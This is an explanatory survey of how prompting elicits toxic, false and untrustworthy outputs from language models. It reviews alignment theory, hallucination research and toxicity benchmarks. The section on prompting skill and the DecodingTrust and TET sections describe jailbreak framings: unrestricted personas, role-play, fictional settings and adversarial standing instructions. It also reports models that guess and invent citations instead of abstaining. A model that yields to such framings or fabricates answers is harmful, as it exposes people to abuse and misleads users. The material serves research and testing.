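# Toxic, False and Untrustworthy Outputs from Language Models: How Prompting Elicits Them and How Auditing Outputs Helps

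## What counts as a toxic, false or untrustworthy output, and how prompts affect it

A large language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next token is after a given stretch of text. A token is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the software picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. The prompt is the text that the process starts from. It contains whatever the user typed, plus any standing instructions from the company that deploys the chatbot, which the user usually does not see. Unless that company has added a search tool or something similar, no step in the process checks whether a sentence is true.

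The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages in training such a model. In pre-training, developers have the model make predictions on billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal settings when it is wrong. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether a recipe or a rant. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Much of a chatbot's helpfulness comes from post-training, as does its tendency to refuse requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, makes the same distinction. Language models can continue any input, but OpenAI has tuned its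 own on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant.

A refusal is a continuation like any other. Post-training has made it probable after certain prompts, and changing the prompt changes that probability. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover everything that comes up in real use. It adds that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

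### Abuse, falsehood and text that only looks reliable

Toxic output is text that insults, threatens, demeans or dehumanises people, as judged by a stated criterion. A mild case is a roast, in which a user asks the chatbot to make fun of them. OpenAI wants its models to generally comply with such requests, despite its default policy against abuse.

A toxicity rate means little to someone who does not know which definition of toxicity produced it, because definitions differ. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collects several from earlier research and from technology companies. Google's Jigsaw unit defines toxic remarks as rude or disrespectful ones that drive people away from a conversation. Another definition covers severe or insulting language and personal attacks. A third adds implicit toxicity, which is expressed through euphemism, sarcasm or metaphor and which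 readers can recognise only with some knowledge of social norms. A roast full of swear words is toxic under any definition that counts swear words, but it may well not be under Jigsaw's, since the target asked to be roasted. A politely worded sneer at an ethnic group could be toxic under Jigsaw's definition but not under one that counts swear words.

False output comes in two forms, which readers cannot always tell apart from the text alone. One is hallucination, in which a model presents a false or invented statement as fact without being asked for a falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. They argue that models hallucinate because training and most tests reward guessing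 over admitting ignorance.

Disinformation is false content made to mislead, where the intent is that of the person instructing the model, not the model's own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) also separates disinformation from unintentional misinformation by whether an actor means to deceive or cause harm. The false sentence "the town library closed in March" is a hallucination when it answers an honest question about opening hours, but disinformation when it appears in a fake news item that a user ordered. Anyone classifying the sentence therefore needs to see the prompt too. The hallucination calls for better accuracy or an "I don't know", while the request for fake news calls for a refusal.

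Researchers do not agree on what counts as a "hallucination." Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include fluent text that external evidence does not support, even if nobody has shown it to be false. NIST prefers the term "confabulation" and also counts outputs that diverge from the prompt or contradict earlier statements in the same exchange. Two studies that use different definitions can therefore correctly report different hallucination rates for the same answers.

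The last category, untrustworthy output, is text that a reader cannot safely rely on, whether or not it is false. The standard example is the invented citation. Kalai and his co-authors asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, all wrong, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001. Most readers assume that somebody has looked up a title and year, but none of the models searched the web. NIST is also concerned that made-up sources and reasoning can lead people to trust an answer they should not. Even a true claim can come with a fictitious source, which a reader cannot use to verify it.

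Text can also be unreliable because it offers nothing to check. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared what two fairly small models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, wrote on the same five topics under neutral prompts and under prompts that requested misinformation. Phrases like "many residents", "local officials" and "in recent months" appeared between 0.90 and 1.68 times per paragraph in the requested misinformation, depending on the topic, and never in the neutral texts. The samples were small, with 18 to 20 neutral texts and 27 to 34 misinformation texts for each model and topic, and counting phrases from a fixed list measures style, not whether anyone believes the text. Still, the pattern makes sense, because quoting an unnamed official leaves nobody to deny the quotation.

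*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) argues that separate research communities study these ways of misleading people and use incompatible vocabularies. It sorts them by mechanism into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion (roughly, putting things in a misleading way). Only fabrication requires a false statement, which is a good reason to keep "untrustworthy" separate from "false".

### Who brings a bad output about

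The person whose prompt produces a false output often has no bad purpose. Someone who asks for a person's birthday, for example, just wants the date. OpenAI classes such cases as execution errors, and its examples include a wrong medication dose, which shows that a wrong answer to an innocent question can have serious consequences.

Other users build a mistake into the prompt. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user remarks that television newscasters can read their thoughts. OpenAI counts a reply that agrees as a violation, and wants the model to acknowledge the remark and then ask about times when the broadcast did not match what the user was thinking. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), in reviewing explanations for hallucination, notes that human raters demonstrably prefer responses that agree with them, so post-training on their ratings can reward agreement over accuracy.

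Some users want the model to produce harmful text. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) lists fake news articles, social media posts, misleading answers and rewritten claims among the false content people use models to produce. It also covers research on content tailored to a particular audience or written to stir up fear or anger.

The company that writes the standing instructions is the easiest of the four to overlook. The *Model Spec* lets a developer who builds a product on OpenAI's models give instructions that outrank the user's, within limits that OpenAI sets, and the user may never learn of them. OpenAI has promised not to use such hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products. It encourages outside developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it beyond its general usage policies. A user can therefore ask a sincere question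 and receive a falsehood that the developer ordered in advance, with no way to tell it from an honest error.

### How much skill a prompt takes

Skilled prompting means using wording, framing or persistence to get an output that a plain request would not produce. Prompting can be more or less skilled.

The simplest kind of prompt is the direct prompt, which states its aim openly. It is enough to elicit a hallucination or a roast. A user who meets a refusal can go slightly further by rewording the request or splitting it into parts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attacks on current systems have become harder, but this sort of rephrasing still sometimes works.

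Disguised prompts are in the middle and wrap the same aim in a role or a story. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reviews earlier work and lists recurring types, including personas free of restrictions, storytelling, fictional settings, and persuasion by emotional appeal or claims of authority. At the far end, specialists work on one system for a long time, sometimes with programs that generate and refine attempts automatically. They are usually looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that defeats a system's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. "Jailbreaking" alone is a broader term, which NIST uses for any deliberate manipulation of prompts to get around output controls.

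The scale measures the effort of whoever finds a method first, but the next person may only have to copy it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites a study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. A result like "this took an expert several days" is reassuring only if the expert's method stays private or the developer fixes the weakness.

A system's safety under ordinary prompts is also a poor guide to its safety under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes tests for AI systems, treats safety under ordinary or openly harmful prompts and robustness under attack as related but separate properties. A system that already answers many harmful requests may show a smaller drop in safety under attack because its safety was low to begin with. Another system may score better under attack than without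 it if its developer has trained it to reject anything that resembles a jailbreak, including harmless requests. So the size of the drop means very little without the starting level. It also helps to know whether the system still does useful work, since a system can be perfectly safe by refusing every request.

### Safeguards, checks and audits

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful output, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. Another safeguard is a filter, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classes as harmful. A chatbot is a system that contains a model, and filters are part of the system, so the same model can behave differently in two products. Developers commonly combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. They have less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download. The *International AI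 Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove safeguards from these models more easily and run them where nobody monitors the results.

Most safeguards target harmful requests. They do much less about factual errors in answers to harmless questions, such as a wrong date, so readers have to catch these errors themselves. ChatGPT displays a general notice that users should check important facts.

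A person can check a single output before relying on it, for example by looking up a citation or phoning the library. In an output audit, people, programs or both systematically check a sample of a model's outputs against stated criteria to estimate how often the system fails. This helps a company decide whether to deploy a chatbot or where to assign human reviewers.

Checking a single answer and auditing a large sample can't replace each other. Suppose a chatbot invents a source in 1 of every 50 answers. A user who checks one answer will find no invented source 98% of the time, and a user who checks ten will find none about 82% of the time, so many users will report that the chatbot works well. An audit of several hundred answers would reveal the problem, but a user would still have to check their own answer to know whether it was affected.

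The choice of sample matters as much as its size. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. These trials are decent evidence of a persistent fault on this question, but they show almost nothing about the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as tax law.

The reliability of a check or an audit depends on the checker. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. Large audits often use an automated judge, which is a word list, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. These judges also make errors.

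### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on how easily bad outputs arise and how much auditing helps.

- Theory can cover every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has built yet, but a proof that some prompt will succeed leaves open how hard that prompt is to find.
- Benchmarks put the same prompts and the same scoring rule to many models, which makes comparison fair, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use.
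- Audits of public chatbots test the product that people actually use, with its safeguards in place, and their results can go out of date as soon as the company changes it.
- Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, can prove with one success that a failure is possible, whereas a run of failed attempts shows only what that team could not do in the time it had.
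- Cases from real use establish that a bad output reached someone and what it cost them, but they come without a count of all the outputs that caused no trouble, so they yield no rate.
- Studies of how outputs are judged measure whether people and automated judges reach the same verdicts, and two judges can agree and both be wrong.
- Experiments on human reviewers measure directly how many bad outputs people catch, under conditions that may be kinder than a busy working day.

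## What theory says about prompts, errors and the limits of testing

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For each prompt, the chance p of a bad output on one try is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers we count as bad.

### Why training rarely brings p to zero

A model converts each token's score into a probability with an exponential function, which never returns zero, so every string of tokens has a nonzero probability. Many products discard the least likely tokens before picking one, which rules out some answers, but a bad answer may contain no token unlikely enough to be discarded.

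Post-training lowers the probability of bad answers, but it mostly penalises answers that appear during training. If a model gives a bad answer to some prompt once in a million tries, and the developer samples 10,000 answers, there is a 99% chance that the bad answer never appears. Penalties on similar answers may also lower its probability, but nothing guarantees this.

Developers also deliberately limit how far training moves a model from its base model, because a model that moves too far can lose useful abilities. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), researchers typically measure progress by the average reward a model earns for a fixed KL divergence from the base model, a measure of how much the two models' probability distributions differ. The best possible trade-off comes from multiplying each answer's base probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's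 reward and λ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the base model, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The multiplier is always positive, so any answer the base model could give remains possible. Suppose the base model gives a bad answer 10% of the time, good answers earn a reward of 1, bad ones earn 0, and λ is 0.1. After ideal training, the bad answer still appears about once in 200,000 tries.

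### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

Once in 200,000 sounds safe, but it is the rate for one prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions some other prompt will bring the bad behaviour out, however rare it was to begin with. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 on a given behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by its average score. They then write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two parts:

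P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. The parts could correspond to different sources in the training data, such as an abusive forum and an encyclopedia. A prompt changes the weights because text that is much more likely under one part than the other is evidence for that part.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

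- α is greater than zero.
- The two parts keep differing by at least a fixed amount β, measured as KL divergence per sentence, however long the text before has become.
- The bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

Then for any small margin ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. A length of (1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences is sufficient.

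Because the formula uses the logarithm of α, making the bad part much rarer increases the guaranteed length only slightly. Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 from experiments on Meta's LLaMA models. With the values that favour the defender most (α about 1 in 10 trillion and β equal to 5) and ε set to 0.1, the formula gives about seven sentences. If further training then made the bad part a thousand times rarer, the guaranteed length would grow by less than a sentence and a half.

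Two of the theorem's assumptions are missing from the summary people sometimes give, that "any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be triggered". A model that inserted an insult into one sentence in a million, at random and regardless of context, would have a non-zero probability of being rude, but no prompt could raise that probability, because no part of the model is persistently rude. The argument therefore depends on whether real models contain parts that persistently behave badly.

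The evidence on that is suggestive but limited. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the true parts from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. The original model's behaviour worsened over roughly three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. They tested only two behaviours, agreeableness and anti-immigration views, and one family of models from 2023. They leave to future work whether real models decompose in this way. Their scores also apply only to the next sentence, which matters for disinformation because a user typically wants a whole article.

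Two extensions of the theory cover situations closer to a public chatbot. The first adds standing instructions from the developer. These help, but the prompt length sufficient to elicit bad behavior grows only in proportion to the length of the instructions. In the experiment, the default instructions delayed the deterioration by about one sentence. The second extension covers conversations, where the model's own refusals become part of the text it continues. This strengthens the well-behaved part of the model, so a user needs more text in total than with a single prompt.

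Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the model trained on human feedback than in the base model. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with the right prompt.

### Filters outside the model

The theorem covers models with fixed weights that developers steer by training or by prompts, so it does not cover a separate filter. Suppose a filter blocks every answer that contains a particular slur. Some prompt may still make the model very likely to write the slur, but the probability that the user sees it is zero. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could also, in theory, serve as a guardrail.

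Not every added step has this effect. In best-of-n sampling, the software generates n drafts, scores them and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to this method and find that the sufficient prompt length grows by only (ln n)/β. With β equal to 5, a hundred drafts add less than one sentence. If all the drafts are bad, the software must still show one of them, whereas a filter can block them all.

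*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reports that best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the base model. This does not conflict with Wolf and colleagues' result, because a method can achieve nearly the highest possible average reward and still fail on the worst prompt.

A system with a filter may still be unsafe. If a prompt makes 99% of the model's answers bad and the filter misses 1 bad answer in 1,000, about 1 request in 1,000 gets a bad answer past the filter. This assumes a fixed miss rate, but an attacker will look for the kinds of answer that the filter misses.

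### Why innocent questions get false answers

Kalai and colleagues explain false answers to innocent questions by comparing two tasks, generating a true statement and recognising one. They show that a base model that is bad at recognising errors must also generate them, even if every sentence in its training data is true.

A language model can be tested on a set of plausible statements, N of which are false. Half the test items are true statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are false statements picked at random from the set. The model counts as judging a statement "valid" if it gives that statement a probability above 1/N. It can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting a true statement or accepting a false one.

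- It accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2N) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/N, which is more than twice as much.
- It rejects a true statement. A well-calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. True statements can absorb only a little of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/N and there are few of them compared with the false ones. The rest has to go to false statements.

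Adding the two cases gives the result:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when recognising) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ measures poor calibration, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pre-training keeps it small. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 10% of the test items about birthdays and δ is negligible, it must give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time.

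Models have the most trouble telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of grammar from many examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% wrong. This also explains why models rarely invent a country's capital, since every capital appears many times.

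The one-off argument explains invented citations less well. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that publications usually appear in several places, so the argument predicts few errors about them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. That is plausible, but it is a different explanation, and their bound does not establish it.

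Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of language. The title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) contradicts their claim that hallucination is avoidable, but a negligible rate would satisfy most users.

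### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model could abstain, but post-training doesn't teach it to, and Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would earn 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points on average, and abstaining would be better.

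More generally, if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

To see how this affects a real safeguard, Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models from 2025. They then added a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting their published scores, so rounding may shift them by a point.

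| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and roughly two-thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about a leaderboard based on accuracy would leave the check out.

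Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. When they did this, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, so the wording of a prompt affects how often a model makes things up. But the models still abstained too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to everything. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty.

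The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage one remedy, but not how much of today's hallucination they have caused. Studies of training offer some more direct evidence. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers during training eliminated abstention and led to many hallucinations. The obvious fix, scoring +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, often produced models that abstained on every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Incentives clearly matter, but a sensible scoring rule can still produce a useless model if training goes badly.

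### Repeated tries

Even a small p matters when many people use a system. If each try has a chance p of a bad output, it has a chance 1 − p of a good one. The chance that n independent tries all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one bad output is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at 69 tries and reaches about 95% at 300. A failure that happens on average once in a million tries also has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million requests.

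The formula assumes that p is the same every time and that the tries are independent. Suppose instead that 1 prompt in 100 always fails and the other 99 never do. The average failure rate is still 1%, but a user who repeats one randomly chosen prompt 100 times has a 1% chance of seeing a failure, while a user who tries all 100 prompts once is certain to see one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each prompt its own probability of failure, p. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. They measured p for individual prompts and found many values below 1% but above zero, including for prompts that the model refused most of the time. A refusal on one try is therefore weak evidence about the next hundred tries.

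They also tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. They took the ten highest values of p in the test and extended the trend to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but a test that records only passes and failures provides no basis for a forecast if every prompt passes.

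### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers try n prompts and see no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the same formula gives a limit on how high it could plausibly be. Find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of n trials finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. For 30 trials, the exact bound is about 9.5%. One health study had no failures in 90 prompts, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.3%. At that rate, the next 100 requests would have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

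The "95%" describes the method. If the true rate were 3.3% or more, a test of 90 prompts would find no failures at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3.3%. That probability would also depend on what else the testers know about the system.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. The same question applies to tests of language models. If an automated judge catches only 80% of bad outputs, the bound for 90 clean trials rises from 3.3% to about 4.1%. It rises more, to 9.5%, if the 90 prompts are 30 questions in three wordings each and the wordings always lead to the same result, because the testers then have only 30 independent trials.

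### When someone chooses prompts to cause a failure

The bound applies to the average failure rate over the kind of prompts the testers sampled. Someone who wants a bad output instead looks for the prompt with the highest p, and can use each refusal to decide what to try next.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible prompts, of which ten always fail and the rest never do. The average failure rate is 0.1%, and a random test of 90 prompts has a 91% chance of finding no failures. The 3.3% bound would be correct, since 0.1% is below it. But anyone who finds or is given one of the ten prompts will get a bad output every time they use it.

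Testing more random prompts helps only slowly, because testers would need about 700 for an even chance of hitting one of the ten. Jones and colleagues' forecasts don't solve the problem either, because they assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. To learn what failures a determined user could find, testers have to search as that user would, which is the purpose of red teaming.

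## Benchmark tests for toxicity and truthfulness

In a benchmark test, researchers give every model a fixed list of prompts rather than searching for the prompt that works best against one system. Software usually scores the answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them.

One answer per prompt is often too few, since a model can refuse on one try and comply on the next. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) treats the model and the classifier that labels its output as one system. This is useful for interpreting benchmark scores, since a new classifier can change a score as much as a new model can.

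### RealToxicityPrompts and TruthfulQA

Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts in 2020. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Luong, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a dataset of 100,000 sentences from web text. Testers split each sentence, give the model the first part, and check whether the model's ending is toxic. They score toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit.

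Gehman and colleagues defined their main measure, "toxicity probability", as the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 answers scores 0.5 or higher for toxicity. It is easy to misread as the chance that a single answer is toxic. If each answer had an independent 1.5% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be about 31%.

TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2021, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including misconceptions, conspiracy theories and fiction. A model that repeats what people commonly say will get many of them wrong. These errors differ from the invented birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied, because a popular myth appears many times in the training data. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) states that the main lesson of TruthfulQA was that bigger models aren't automatically more truthful and may only sound more convincing.

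### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in DecodingTrust

In *DecodingTrust* (2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts to test the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which had been through post-training. They picked 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic prompts and ran them under both ordinary standing instructions and adversarial ones written to elicit toxic output. They used GPT-3, an older model without this post-training, for comparison.

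| Model | Standing instructions | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | none | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | ordinary | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | ordinary | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | adversarial | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | adversarial | 100% | 100% |

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarised these results as a toxicity probability of around 32% after "benign prompts", rising to 100% after adversarial ones. Its description of the 32% is misleading because the prompts came from the toxic set and only the standing instructions were benign. With non-toxic prompts, the figure was about 1% or lower, even with 25 chances per prompt to produce a toxic output.

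Writing the adversarial instructions took almost no skill. Wang and colleagues tried 33 of them, including some that told the model to role-play or to say the opposite of what it meant, and all of them produced toxic text. The most effective one told the model to add swear words.

They also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new prompts meant to be harder than the originals. These raised GPT-3's toxicity scores. But under ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had toxicity probabilities of 7% to 19% on the new prompts, compared with 31% to 32% on the original toxic ones. So which prompt set is harder can depend on the model.

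### Whether the model merely obeyed

One objection to the 100% figure is that a model told to be toxic is only following instructions. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, partly conceded this to Stanford HAI, saying that doing what the user asks is nominally good, but that adversarial and even benign prompts can lead to problematic outcomes.

A stronger reply is that the order to be toxic was in the standing instructions in this experiment, so the person who reads the abuse may never have asked for it. When a user does ask for it, the target is often someone else. Developers train models to refuse some requests because obeying them can hurt people who had no say in the request.

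The same models also obeyed more readily on some subjects than others. Wang and colleagues gave them 1,152 prompts containing stereotypes about 24 demographic groups and asked whether they agreed. Both models mostly disagreed, even when the standing instructions told them to ignore their content policy. They agreed much more often when the instructions also told them to be biased against a particular group, and GPT-4 did so more often than GPT-3.5. But the models were less likely to agree with stereotypes about drug dealing and terrorism than with those about greed or leadership. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the models specifically on the more sensitive topics. If so, training can limit obedience, and it is useful to measure those limits.

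The objection is right about what the 100% toxicity probability means, though, since nobody encounters it by accident. Some of the text scored as toxic may also have been harmless. For example, Perspective would score a roast full of swear words as toxic even if the user had asked for it.

### Everyday requests to ChatGPT

To test more ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as writing a poem or solving a coding problem, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) used Alpaca-GPT4 in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*. This training set contains 52,002 requests with GPT-4's answers. The requests aren't a log of real conversations, but they look much more like what people ask chatbots than half-sentences from online arguments do. The researchers had GPT-3.5 sort the requests into seven kinds of task, with an error rate of about 11% in a sample of 1,000, and scored the answers with Perspective.

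Creative writing had the highest average score, 0.036, and coding had the lowest, 0.018. The other five kinds of task fell between 0.021 and 0.031. The paper describes creative writing as up to twice as likely to produce toxic answers, but these are average scores, not likelihoods, and even the highest is very small. Only 13 of the 52,002 answers, or about 1 in 4,000, scored above 0.5. Some of those 13 answered requests for abuse, such as an alliterative insult, while others answered innocent language questions, such as a request for a word to replace "stupid".

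The paper's claim that German and Portuguese can double the toxicity of answers depends on comparing them with low-scoring languages such as Czech. The test translated the ten prompts with the most toxic answers into other languages. German averaged 0.456 and Portuguese 0.420, about twice the 0.212 for Czech but roughly level with English at 0.421. Several other languages scored lower than English. Some of the German score may also come from the scoring service, Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

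Zhang and colleagues also found that some deliberately toxic prompts from earlier studies had stopped working on ChatGPT, and that most jailbreaks lose their effect as OpenAI updates the system. But plain requests still worked. Twenty short requests for insults in various literary styles produced an average score of 0.478, with a maximum of 0.892. ChatGPT refused only when asked to insult an identifiable group, such as a nationality. Tests that used only the old prompts would therefore have greatly underestimated how easy it was to get abuse from ChatGPT.

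### Prompts from real users

Luong and colleagues built the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity dataset (TET) from more than a million real conversations between the public and 25 language models. They used a classifier called HateBERT to find 6,571 prompts whose answers looked hateful, then gave those prompts to five open models. They ranked the prompts by how toxic the new answers were and kept the 2,546 that ranked highest on at least one of six kinds of toxicity. Many of these prompts contain jailbreaks that users had invented.

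The dataset is therefore a collection of hard cases and cannot show how often an ordinary user receives abuse. Its contribution is a comparison with ToxiGen, an older collection of statements about 13 minority groups that GPT-3 wrote. To test a chatbot with ToxiGen, researchers show it seven statements and ask for more in the same style. Luong and colleagues selected ToxiGen prompts that were about as toxic as those in TET, so any difference in the answers had to come from some other feature of the prompts. ChatGPT's answers had an average toxicity of 24.4 out of 100 on TET and 5.3 on ToxiGen. Answers from Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model averaged 23.0 and 11.8.

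A filter that only checks prompts for rude words would therefore miss many that elicit toxic answers. Luong and colleagues recommend developing classifiers that predict whether a prompt will lead to a toxic answer, whether or not the prompt itself is toxic. The ChatGPT study supports this, since the correlation between prompt toxicity and answer toxicity was only 0.34 across its 52,002 requests.

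The rankings in TET need more careful interpretation. Five of the tested models also helped to select the prompts, so the dataset over-represents prompts that elicit toxic outputs from them. This may explain part of the gap between OpenChat 3.5, which helped with the selection and had an average toxicity score of 58.5, and ChatGPT, which did not help and averaged 24.4. The rankings also change with the kind of prompt. Across the whole of TET, ChatGPT was less toxic than Microsoft's Orca 2 7B, which averaged 41.8. But on 97 prompts that shared one jailbreak template, ChatGPT averaged 58.3 and Orca 2 only 25.8.

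### Seven open models

In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) reused the DecodingTrust prompts on seven models that anyone can download. Two are "Instruct" versions, which were trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 21% | 98% |
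| Bloom 7B | 10% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 5% | 79% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6% | 87% |

The paper describes toxicity probability as the average toxicity score of the outputs. That can't be right, because the average would then be higher than the average maximum, which the paper also reports (0.84 for Gemma on toxic prompts, for example). The figures make sense if they are shares of prompts, as in DecodingTrust.

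Instruction training cut Llama's figure by more than a third on toxic prompts and by almost nine-tenths on non-toxic ones. But on toxic prompts, even the better of the two Instruct models had about twice the toxicity probability that GPT-3.5 had in 2023. This comparison is rough because Perspective may have changed between the two tests.

All seven models date from 2022 to 2024, so the study doesn't show how the newest systems behave. It is still relevant because people can keep running old open models for years. The researchers also read a selection of the toxic answers and found that they tended to mirror the prompt, with swearing leading to more swearing.

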